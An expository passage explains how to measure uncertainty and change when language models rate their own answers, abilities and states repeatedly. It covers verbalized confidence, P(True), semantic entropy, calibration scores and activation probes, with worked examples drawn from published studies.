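# Measuring uncertainty and change when a language model evaluates itself repeatedly

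## What it means to ask a model to evaluate itself more than once

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. For any passage, it computes a probability for each token that might come next (a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark). A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the passage, and the program repeats the computation on the longer passage. A chatbot produces all its text this way, including its replies when a user asks how sure it is of an answer, whether its proof holds or how it is feeling.

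A self-evaluation is any such statement or score about the model's own answer, ability, character or state. Researchers and companies already rely on self-evaluations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) lists studies that ask models for their confidence as a number, studies that give them emotion questionnaires, and welfare assessments in which the AI company Anthropic has its models rate their own sentiment. A single reply is weak evidence, because the next run may give a different one. Researchers often also want to know whether the evaluation changes, for example after a correction or over a long conversation. Both are reasons to ask the model more than once. A round is one pass in which the model evaluates itself, and it may consist of several samples.

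### Why one prompt gives several replies

Suppose a model has answered a question and the user asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The model might give the digit 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.2. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the reply is 7 every time. Chatbots usually sample instead, drawing the token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Two draws agree only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38), even though neither the model nor the question has changed.

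Temperature (T) controls how much the draws vary. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the distribution stays the same. At T = 0.5 the probability of 7 in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.66, at T = 2 it falls to 0.42, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Two other settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, ran Anthropic's Claude models at their default top-p of 0.7. In the example, the probabilities of 7 and 8 together already exceed 0.7, so 6 would never appear under that setting. The spread of repeated replies therefore depends on both the model and its settings, and a figure for the spread means little without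 the settings.

Longer replies leave more room for divergence. If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning before its rating, each token it samples becomes part of the text on which later probabilities depend. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, that token selection alone can lead to entirely different answers. Slightly rewording a request can also change the answer significantly, as in their example of asking a model to count the full stops in a short string.

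### Answers, abilities and states

When a model judges whether its answer to a trivia question is right, the judgement is about the world, and anyone with the answer key can check it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that, in their method, the validity of an answer is an external fact even though the model supplied the answer.

Researchers can also check a model's claims about its ability, though this takes more work. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. They set the training target for each question by sampling 30 answers and counting the correct ones. They discuss the target's flaws. For example, if a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a whole number in that range at random, it will be right about three times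 in four and will seem to "know" the answer. A trained model might also learn how hard a question is for anyone rather than what it knows itself.

Asking a model about an ability and testing that ability can give conflicting results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that the untrained model correctly answered a direct question about a brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it did not know when the words "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. In another example, the model replied that it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew.

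A self-report is a model's evaluation of its own state or character. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, ask models how happy they are "right now, from 0 to 9", without taking a position on whether the models have experiences at all. No answer key exists for such questions, so researchers cannot mark self-reports right or wrong, and several of the standard scores below do not apply to them. Researchers can still measure how stable self-reports are and compare them with the model's behaviour or internal activity.

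### The formats

The simplest format is verbalized confidence, in which the model states how certain it is as a number or in words. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a model that is asked for 952 − 55, answers 897, and states its confidence as "61%" or "Medium".

Words express uncertainty less precisely than numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies of human speakers and listeners in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Words have to be converted into numbers before they can be used in a calculation, and the choice of conversion matters. Tian and colleagues tried two methods. One took the values from a survey of 123 people. The other assigned each phrase a value based on how often the model had been right when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. *How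 Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has the models themselves give a number between 0 and 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain".

To measure P(True), the experimenter also asks the model a question, but uses the probabilities behind the reply. The prompt repeats the original question, presents the model's answer as a "proposed answer", and offers the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability of "(A)", whichever letter the model would have written. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so Tian and colleagues sampled the true-or-false reply repeatedly and used the share of "True" as an estimate. They usually took ten samples, which limits the estimate to steps of 0.1.

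Sequence likelihood is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer as it wrote them, so it requires no further queries. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) computes it as the exponential of the mean log-probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the length-adjusted value is 0.71. Without the adjustment, long answers would look uncertain merely because they are long. Lin and colleagues describe a more basic problem that remains, which is that these probabilities belong to particular wordings rather than to the claims they express. A claim that can be phrased in twenty ways may have a low probability in each of them. A false sentence can also have a high probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example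 "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before.

For states and character, the usual format is a questionnaire item with a fixed scale, such as the 0-to-9 happiness question. The remaining option, free text, lets the model give answers that don't fit the scale, but two replies rarely match word for word, so comparing them requires judging whether they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy includes that judgement in its measure of how much the replies vary.

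These formats can give different results on the same conversation. Tran tracked several of them over the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. As the user sent more messages, verbalized confidence fell, even where accuracy stayed flat. Sequence likelihood often rose on the same turns, and P(True) barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. A report that a model "became less confident" is therefore incomplete without the format used to measure confidence.

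### One digit, or the average over digits

A rating on a fixed scale allows a choice that is easy to overlook. In the example above, sampling returns 7, 8 or 6. The expected value weights each digit by its probability:

0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.1

The figure 7.1 is the mean of the distribution from which the model's answer would be sampled. The model itself would write a single digit, which typically lies about 0.7 points (one standard deviation) from that mean. Averaging many sampled digits would also give a value near 7.1, but would take many times the computation.

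Martorell and Bianchi take the probabilities for the first token of the answer, keep those for the ten digits, rescale them, and compute the average, or expected digit. The rescaling loses little, since the digits held 99.9% of the probability on average and never less than 72%. In one of their conversations, the model writes 5 while the expected digit is 5.29. They also compared the greedy, sampled and expected digits for the same 32,000 answers. The greedy digit bunched on a few values, while the expected digit spread about as widely as the sampled one. For happiness, the expected digit had a correlation of 0.44 with a probe (a simple direction used to read a property from a model's internal activations), compared with 0.35 for the greedy digit and 0.31 for the sampled digit. For impulsiveness, the three readings hardly differed.

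Lin and colleagues used a cruder version in 2022, a weighted sum over the five most likely tokens. Both versions require access to the model's probabilities. The average can also mislead. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to 2 and 0.5 to 9 has an expected digit of 5.5, which looks like a middling rating, although the model would never give one. Because the expected digit does not depend on sampling, running the prompt a second time adds almost nothing unless something else changes.

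### Three ways to ask again

The cleanest way to repeat a self-evaluation is to start a fresh conversation each time. Every run then begins from the same text and includes nothing from the other runs, so the replies are independent draws, and their spread shows how uncertain the model is under fixed conditions. Xiong and colleagues repeat the identical prompt and use the share of sampled answers that agree with the original answer as a confidence score. They also try paraphrased questions and misleading hints, which additionally test whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes or the model is pressured.

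A fresh conversation can also separate the judge from the author. In a method that Xiong and colleagues call self-probing, the model answers in one chat session and rates the answer in another. The method is inspired by how people often spot errors in others' work more easily than in their own. It is uncertain how far this applies to models. Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model typically has no explicit way of knowing whether it wrote a passage or a third party supplied it.

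Asking again within one conversation measures something different, because the model computes its new probabilities from a passage that now includes the earlier question and reply. This design is right for studying how an evaluation changes over a conversation, but it is poor for estimating uncertainty because the model can simply repeat its earlier number. The wording of the repeat request is also not always neutral. Tran's version tells the model not to change its answer unless it is sure that it was wrong. Asking again also does little to remove errors. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B still gave after one repeat request, further requests up to the fifth turn corrected two, and a fresh chat corrected none.

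Asking the question in a side branch avoids part of this problem. The experimenter copies the conversation up to a certain turn, adds the rating question to the copy, records the rating and discards the copy. The original conversation then continues unaffected, because a model in this setting carries only the text from one turn to the next, and the original text contains neither the question nor the rating. Martorell and Bianchi, who call this procedure a measurement replay, could therefore ask many questions at the same point in a conversation without one affecting another. The question still affects the model within the branch, though, and they found that a rating question displaces the state it is meant to measure.

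In the remaining design, the model is given its earlier self-evaluation and asked for a revision. Liang and colleagues describe a large family of such methods as self-evaluation followed by self-update, in which the model assesses its output and the assessment is then used to improve the output or the model. The later round is meant to depend on the earlier one, so this design can test whether a model makes good use of its own criticism. It cannot show how sure the model was initially, since the rounds may agree only because the model accepted the evaluation it was given.

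What ten ratings of 7 in a row mean depends on how they were collected. If they come from ten fresh conversations, they are good evidence of a narrow distribution. If they come from ten turns of one conversation, the model may be copying its earlier ratings. If they come from a revision loop, they show that the feedback did not change the rating.

### Entropy, calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

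Shannon entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. The distribution 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 has an entropy of 1.49 bits. A model certain of one digit has an entropy of 0, and ten equally likely digits give the maximum of 3.32. Entropy needs no answer key, so it works for self-reports as well as for answers. It describes uncertainty in the sense of Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, who reserve that word for the whole output distribution and use "confidence" for the likelihood of one particular output.

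The other measures compare confidence with correctness. For example, a model gives ten answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them, and four of those are correct. It assigns 0.6 to the other five, and two of those are correct.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. In the example, the gaps are 0.1 (0.9 against 0.8) and 0.2 (0.6 against 0.4), so the ECE is 0.15.

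The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The score over the ten answers is 0.225. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. The example contains 24 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

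One measure can improve while another worsens. Suppose the model had stated 0.6 for all ten answers. Six of the ten are correct, so the ECE would drop to 0, but the confidence would no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and AUROC would fall to 0.5. The Brier score, which is sensitive to both calibration and separation, would worsen slightly to 0.24. Tian and colleagues make the same observation about a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always reports 50%. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is informative.

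Papers also define their metrics differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and measure absolute gaps, while Tian and colleagues describe squared gaps. Tian and colleagues' "AUC" column reports the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not AUROC.

### Where P(True) and verbalized confidence came from

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalized probability" in May 2022. They studied OpenAI's GPT-3 using 21 kinds of arithmetic task. For each subtype of addition and subtraction question, they measured how often GPT-3 was right, then trained it on about 10,000 examples to state that figure as its confidence. The labels were rough because an easy sum got the same low confidence as the hard sums in its group.

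Lin and colleagues then tested the trained model on tasks it had not seen. On questions with several correct answers ("name any prime number below 208"), the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant guess and the 0.374 for a confidence taken from the probability of the answer. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess at 0.153 and worse than the answer probability at 0.104. A model can therefore learn to state a confidence that carries over to new kinds of question, though not to all of them equally well. They also tested an "indirect logit", the probability of the word "True" after the answer, which is close to the measure later called P(True).

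Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic named P(True) and introduced its standard prompt. They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them plain text predictors not trained as assistants. P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but it was reasonably calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them helped further, although less so with long answers such as computer code. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct substantially more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. P(IK) transferred less well. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on a story-completion task.

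By 2023 the models in common use were assistants trained on human feedback, and that training had distorted their probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that asking these models to state their confidence often worked better than estimating it from those probabilities. For GPT-3.5 on the trivia set TriviaQA, confidence stated along with the answer had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for confidence estimated from ten sampled answers and 0.164 for P(True). When the request for a confidence came in a second message, after the answer, the ECE rose to 0.131, but this increase disappeared when the model had to give two guesses instead of one. All of these methods did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

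Xiong and colleagues found that five models, the newest from 2023, mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. The smallest change such a model is likely to show between evaluations is therefore five points, such as a move from 90 to 95. Smaller changes stay hidden. For example, if the probability of writing "90" drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the most likely reply is still "90".

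## Measuring how uncertain a single round of self-evaluation is

An experimenter might show a model its earlier answer to a question in ten new conversations and ask each time whether the answer is right. Six replies might amount to "right", three to "unsure" and one to "wrong".

If the model can only pick one of those three words, the experimenter can count how often it picks each. If it replies freely, entropy over wordings would treat "Yes, that's correct" and "I believe the answer holds" as two outcomes. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping replies that share a meaning and computing entropy over the groups.

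### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure for answers to factual questions. The same procedure works for self-evaluations. It starts by sampling n replies to one prompt at a temperature above zero.

The next step groups the replies by two-way entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model, DeBERTa, to label pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Two replies share a group only if the label is entailment in both directions. "The answer is right, and so is the date" entails "The answer is right", but not vice versa, so these two would go in different groups. The question has to come before each reply, because "Paris" alone makes no claim. To save work, the procedure compares a new reply with just one member of each existing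 group. In a check against 300 hand-labelled outputs, the grouping was accurate for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage.

Each group c then needs a probability. With access to token probabilities, the experimenter adds up the probabilities p(s) of the replies in the group and divides by the total for all sampled replies:

p(c) = Σ p(s) over replies in c / Σ p(s) over all sampled replies

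Without that access, the share of replies in the group takes its place, which gives the discrete version:

p(c) = n_c / n

The last step is the same for both:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For the ten judgements, the discrete version gives 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit when using the natural logarithm), or 1.30 bits. The maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, with three meanings and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, with ten replies that all differ. An entropy of 0.90 nats is therefore about 82% of the maximum on a three-way question but about 39% on a ten-point scale.

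The two versions can disagree when replies differ in length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token reply has a probability of 0.51 and a twenty-token reply 0.012. A terse "That is right" would then count 44 times as much as a long, hedged reply, although the model produced each once. Kuhn and colleagues sometimes reduce this effect with the same length adjustment used for sequence likelihood. The discrete version avoids the problem, which is a good reason to prefer it for self-evaluations, where doubtful replies tend to be longer than confident ones.

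### The first results and their revision

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could identify wrong answers. They used four open models from the OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers to each of about 8,000 questions from each dataset. For the largest model, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than entropy over wordings. When the model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Semantic entropy worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, since higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate.

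Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024. It used the discrete version to extend the method to models whose token probabilities are unavailable, and typically used ten samples. According to McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, the *Nature* paper's main finding is that both versions of the method track how often a model hallucinates (produces fluent but false or arbitrary statements) when answering questions. In McCabe and colleagues' own tests, the two versions also gave nearly the same results on average, so lacking token probabilities makes little difference.

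As printed, the 2023 estimator averages −ln p(c) over the distinct groups with equal weight. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over meanings is 0.33, but the equal-weight average is 1.20 because the unlikely "London" counts as much as Paris. The likelihood-weighted formula above, which McCabe and colleagues take from the later *Nature* paper, weights each group by its probability and gives 0.33.

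Semantic entropy does not always outperform P(True) either. Kuhn and colleagues found it far ahead, but they used models much weaker than today's and showed them only ten worked examples. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Llama 2 70B Chat, and P(True) had the higher AUROC on four of five question sets, including 0.86 against 0.74 on biomedical questions. Results on Falcon 40B Instruct were mixed. Asking a model whether its answer is true can therefore be as informative as resampling the answer, at least with a prompt that contains worked examples.

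### Ten samples underestimate the entropy

A small sample tends to miss rare meanings, which makes the model look more certain than it is. Suppose the model's real probabilities for "right", "unsure" and "wrong" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its true entropy is 0.90. Rounds of ten samples have an average entropy of 0.78, and "wrong" never appears in 35% of them.

The Miller–Madow correction, a standard statistical formula, adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the entropy estimate, where k is the number of meanings observed and n is the number of judgements. For the ten judgements, it adds 2/20 = 0.10 and raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1.00.

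McCabe and colleagues instead borrow from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing method uses f, the number of categories that occur exactly once (singletons), to estimate the sample's coverage, which is the total probability of the meanings already seen. The estimated coverage is 1 − f/n. Dividing k by the coverage gives an estimate of the total number of meanings, assuming that unseen meanings are on average as likely as seen ones. In the example, "Wrong" is the only singleton, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimate is 3.3 meanings. The related Chao–Shen formula scales the group probabilities down by the coverage and gives more weight to groups that a sample could easily have missed. The resulting entropy estimate is 1.06. If the reply format allows only three options, there is no fourth meaning to find, and the estimate of 3.3 is an artefact.

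The Good–Turing count is undefined when all ten replies differ, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate, based on the entailment probabilities between replies, and generally take the larger of the two. They tested the combination on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. With ten samples, it had the lowest error of the discrete estimators on all four question sets. For Gemma-2 on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64 to 0.78. The likelihood-weighted version showed the same underestimation as the discrete one. The 100-sample reference can also miss rare meanings, so the true shortfall may be larger.

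None of these corrections changes the estimate when all ten replies agree, because Miller–Madow adds 0/20 and there are no singletons. But a second meaning with a probability of 0.26 would be absent from 5% of ten-sample rounds, so the model can still be considerably uncertain when ten samples give an entropy of 0.

Grouping errors can bias the estimate upward. If the entailment model puts "It's correct" and "That is correct" in different groups, the entropy rises even though the meaning is the same, and McCabe and colleagues note that this can outweigh the small-sample bias. Chance can also move the estimate up or down. In the example, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.18 nats, which is larger than the Miller–Madow correction. The correction therefore matters most when rounds have different numbers of samples, since a round of fifty will show more entropy than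 a round of ten even if the model hasn't changed.

### Uncertain answers and uncertain judgements

Most research on these measures samples answers, while the running example samples judgements about one fixed answer. The two entropies can differ. A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" ten times, which gives an answer entropy of 0, but split 6/3/1 when asked whether "Sydney" is right. Another model might alternate between "Sydney" and "Canberra" but judge either one "right" every time, which gives a judgement entropy of 0.

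To measure uncertainty in the judgement alone, the experimenter has to hold the answer's text fixed. If the model writes a new answer in each conversation and then judges it, variation in the answers adds to the spread of the judgements. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, always calls A "right" and always calls B "wrong". The pooled judgements have an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the entropy for each answer is zero.

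The entropy of a judgement also doesn't show which verdict is more common. Nine "right" replies and one "wrong" give 0.33 nats, and so do nine "wrong" and one "right". Ten "wrong" replies give 0 because they all agree that the answer is bad. The share of "right" replies is more useful for estimating whether an answer is correct, and it approximates P(True) when the choice is between true and false. Entropy measures how settled the judgement is. A report needs both, along with the counts used to calculate them.

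### Agreement scores and degrees of similarity

A consistency score measures how often repeated outputs agree. The simplest score is the share of replies that match the most common one, which is 0.60 in the example. This share ignores how the remaining replies divide, so splits of 6/3/1 and 6/1/1/1/1 get the same score, although their entropies are 0.90 and 1.23.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of replies that match. Ten replies form 45 pairs. The six "right" replies provide 15 matching pairs and the three "unsure" replies provide 3, so the agreement is 18/45, or 0.40. This estimates the chance that two new samples would agree and, unlike the entropy, has no small-sample bias. Adding the squared shares (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46) would overstate the agreement, because it also compares each reply with itself. Pairwise agreement is easy to explain and doesn't require sorting replies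 into groups, which helps with long texts. It is less sensitive than entropy to rare replies.

Another approach varies the prompt and removes the sampling. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) generate k paraphrases of a prompt, take the greedy reply to each and report the share of the most common reply. This score is useful because it isolates sensitivity to wording, but it does not measure the sampling spread. If "right" is the most likely judgement under every paraphrase, the score is 1.00, even if the model gives "right" a probability of only 0.6 each time. Their results are weaker evidence because they tested their own company's compression method on one model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the method more than doubled agreement in one test but nearly halved it on factual questions in another.

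All the scores so far treat two meanings as either the same or different. "Unsure" is as far from "right" as "wrong" is. Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced, allows for degrees of similarity. It builds a table of similarities between replies or groups, called a kernel, scales it so that the diagonal adds up to 1, and computes

KLE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel, the sizes of its independent components. If different groups have no similarity at all, the eigenvalues lead back to ordinary semantic entropy.

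In the example, the diagonal entries are the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Unsure" has a similarity of 0.5 to both "right" and "wrong", which have a similarity of 0 to each other. Each off-diagonal entry is the similarity times the square root of the product of the two probabilities. The eigenvalues are 0.71, 0.23 and 0.05. Including the similarities lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.74.

Nikitin and colleagues derive the similarities from entailment labels. Each pair of replies is labelled in both directions, and each label adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral or 0 for contradiction to the weight of the link between them. A formula called the heat kernel then spreads similarity along the links. Across 60 combinations of models and question sets, KLE usually predicted errors better than semantic entropy. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.84 against 0.77 for semantic entropy,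 but for Falcon 40B Instruct on questions from Google searches it was slightly lower, at 0.76 against 0.78. KLE also requires choices about weights and kernels that the simple counts don't. The weight for neutral pairs matters particularly for self-descriptions, because many pairs neither entail nor contradict each other.

### Why a repeated error looks like certainty

Measures that only compare a model's outputs with one another cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a consistent correct answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the answers form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. Similarly, a model that judges its wrong answer "right" in all ten conversations gets the same score as a model that is justifiably sure.

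Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers per case from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Claude 4.5 models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and formatting tasks. They extracted each final answer with simple rules and computed the entropy of the answers, without using an entailment model. The samples disagreed in 99 of the 520 cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 61 of those (62%). All five samples agreed in the other 421 cases, and the answer was wrong in 40 of those (9.5%). Disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error, but about two in five errors occurred when all the samples agreed.

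Arana and colleagues conclude that semantic grouping adds little for such tasks. Their comparison cannot really test this, because their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match. It does show that a rule-based parser is enough when the output is a number, a letter or a fixed label, as it is in many self-evaluations.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to detect uncertainty that is hidden when a model repeats the same answer. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score called a logit. The conversion to probabilities keeps only the differences between logits. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 5 and 3. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits, which the conversion discards, is informative because logits tend to be higher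 for material that resembles the training data.

Semantic Energy samples replies and groups them by meaning, as before. A reply's energy is the average logit of its tokens with the sign reversed. The method adds up the energies in each group and divides by the number of samples. Lower energy means more confidence. On questions where all samples had the same meaning, semantic entropy did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%, while Semantic Energy reached 59% to 67% across two models and two question sets. Over all questions, Semantic Energy improved the AUROC by 3 to 6 points.

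An AUROC of 67% still leaves most repeated errors hard to identify. Energy also has a theoretical problem, because it depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so ordinary training does little to constrain that level. Energies from different models are therefore not comparable. Token probabilities cannot replace the logits, since they don't contain the level.

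### Reading the entropy from activations

Sampling ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to avoid this by estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal activations. For each training question, they stored the activations from a single greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that made entropy most uniform within each group, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. The trained probe needs only one answer, and a second version uses activations from before the model has written anything.

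The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and questions. Question type can explain some of the highest values. One biomedical set contains many yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe could score well by detecting the question type. In a more persuasive experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its sampled entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimate also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

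These probes detected wrong answers on new question sets better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 8 to 11 points of AUROC for short answers, but not as well as the sampling methods they were meant to replace. They were trained to predict the entropy of a model's answers, which is low when the model repeats the same error, so they were not trained to flag such errors. An experimenter who wants the entropy of judgements would need to train a new probe on sampled judgements.

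The methods compare as follows for a round of ten samples.

| Measure | Value for 6/3/1 | Model runs per round | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of most common reply | 0.60 | 10 | Grouping, if replies are free text |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.40 | 10 | A way to match two replies |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.90 nats | 10 | Up to 90 entailment checks for free text |
| Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy | Depends on token probabilities | 10 | The same checks, plus token probabilities |
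| Agreement under paraphrase | Requires new replies | 1 per paraphrase | Paraphrases that keep the meaning |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.74 nats with the similarities above | 10 | 90 entailment checks and a choice of kernel |
| Semantic Energy | Depends on logits | 10 | Grouping and raw logits |
| Semantic entropy probe | Gives a probability of high entropy | 1 | Activations and a sampled training set |

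When the model chooses from fixed options such as right, unsure or wrong, the counts, the share of the most common answer and the discrete entropy are enough, and they work with any chatbot. The entailment checks take little compute compared with the sampling, because the model that performs them is small.

### Free-text self-descriptions

Questions such as "How would you describe yourself?" are harder to score because each reply contains several claims. The model might reply once that it keeps no memory between conversations and has no feelings, and another time that it keeps no memory and enjoys puzzles. Neither reply entails the other, so two-way entailment puts them in separate groups even though they share a claim. When the replies are paragraphs, each of the ten may end up in its own group, and the entropy then reaches its maximum of 2.30 whether the replies broadly agree or flatly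 contradict one another. Looser grouping can make the groups depend on the order in which the procedure reads the texts, because text A may match B and B may match C while A does not match C.

Splitting the replies into claims makes the comparison more precise. Kossen and colleagues mention several methods that split factual paragraphs into single facts or sentences and check the uncertainty of each. For self-descriptions, the experimenter would list the claims that appear in the ten replies and record whether each reply affirms, denies or omits each claim.

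Suppose nine of ten replies affirm that the model keeps no memory and one doesn't mention memory, while five deny that it has feelings, two affirm that it does and three don't mention feelings. Splitting the replies into claims shows that they contradict each other about feelings but not about memory. The entropies depend on how omissions are treated. If an omission counts as a third outcome, they are 0.33 for memory and 1.03 for feelings. If only replies that address the claim count, they are 0 and 0.60. Excluding omissions is better for detecting contradictions, while including them also measures whether the model reliably raises a topic. Splitting replies into claims adds a step that can go wrong, since a model that extracts claims may drop a qualification such as "in a sense".

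*Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (de Lima Prestes, 2026), a preprint still under review, is the most direct study of repeated self-descriptions. It used 21 prompts about identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection. Five open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters answered each prompt ten times at each of three temperatures (0.2, 0.7 and 1.0), always in a new conversation, giving 3,150 replies. Within each set of ten replies, the study compared all 45 pairs by word overlap, by the similarity of their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and by whether an entailment model found a contradiction. It also compared the first reply with each of the other nine, but it did not compute entropy.

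Ten people then rated 80 of the pairs for how consistently the model described itself. Word overlap and embedding similarity barely correlated with the average ratings (0.07 and 0.08), while the entailment score had a correlation of 0.80 and the contradiction score one of −0.71. Embeddings capture topic, so two texts about consciousness have similar embeddings even if one claims it and the other denies it. The 80 pairs were deliberately chosen to include clearly consistent and clearly inconsistent pairs, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. Individual raters agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55), but the average over ten raters was reliable.

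At a temperature of 0.7, the share of contradictory pairs ranged from 9% for StableLM Zephyr to 32% for TinyLlama. Lower temperatures generally made the replies more alike. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, StableLM Zephyr's replies became less similar, but its share of contradictory pairs fell from 16% to 8%. This may be because de Lima Prestes counts every pair that is not contradictory as consistent, including pairs about different things, so replies that drift off topic are less likely to contradict each other. By the same definition, the 6/3/1 judgements would have a consistency of 0.87, because only the six pairs of "right" and "wrong" clearly conflict. Their pairwise agreement is 0.40.

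## Finding out how much self-evaluations vary when nothing has changed

Suppose a model rates its confidence in an answer at 0.80 and, after an hour of conversation, at 0.90. The conversation may have made it more confident, or the second rating may just be another draw from the same distribution. To decide, an experimenter first has to measure how much ratings vary when the model, question and conditions stay the same. This variation is the noise floor. A difference between two ratings is evidence of change only if an unchanged model would rarely produce one that large.

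### An untrained model that seemed to learn

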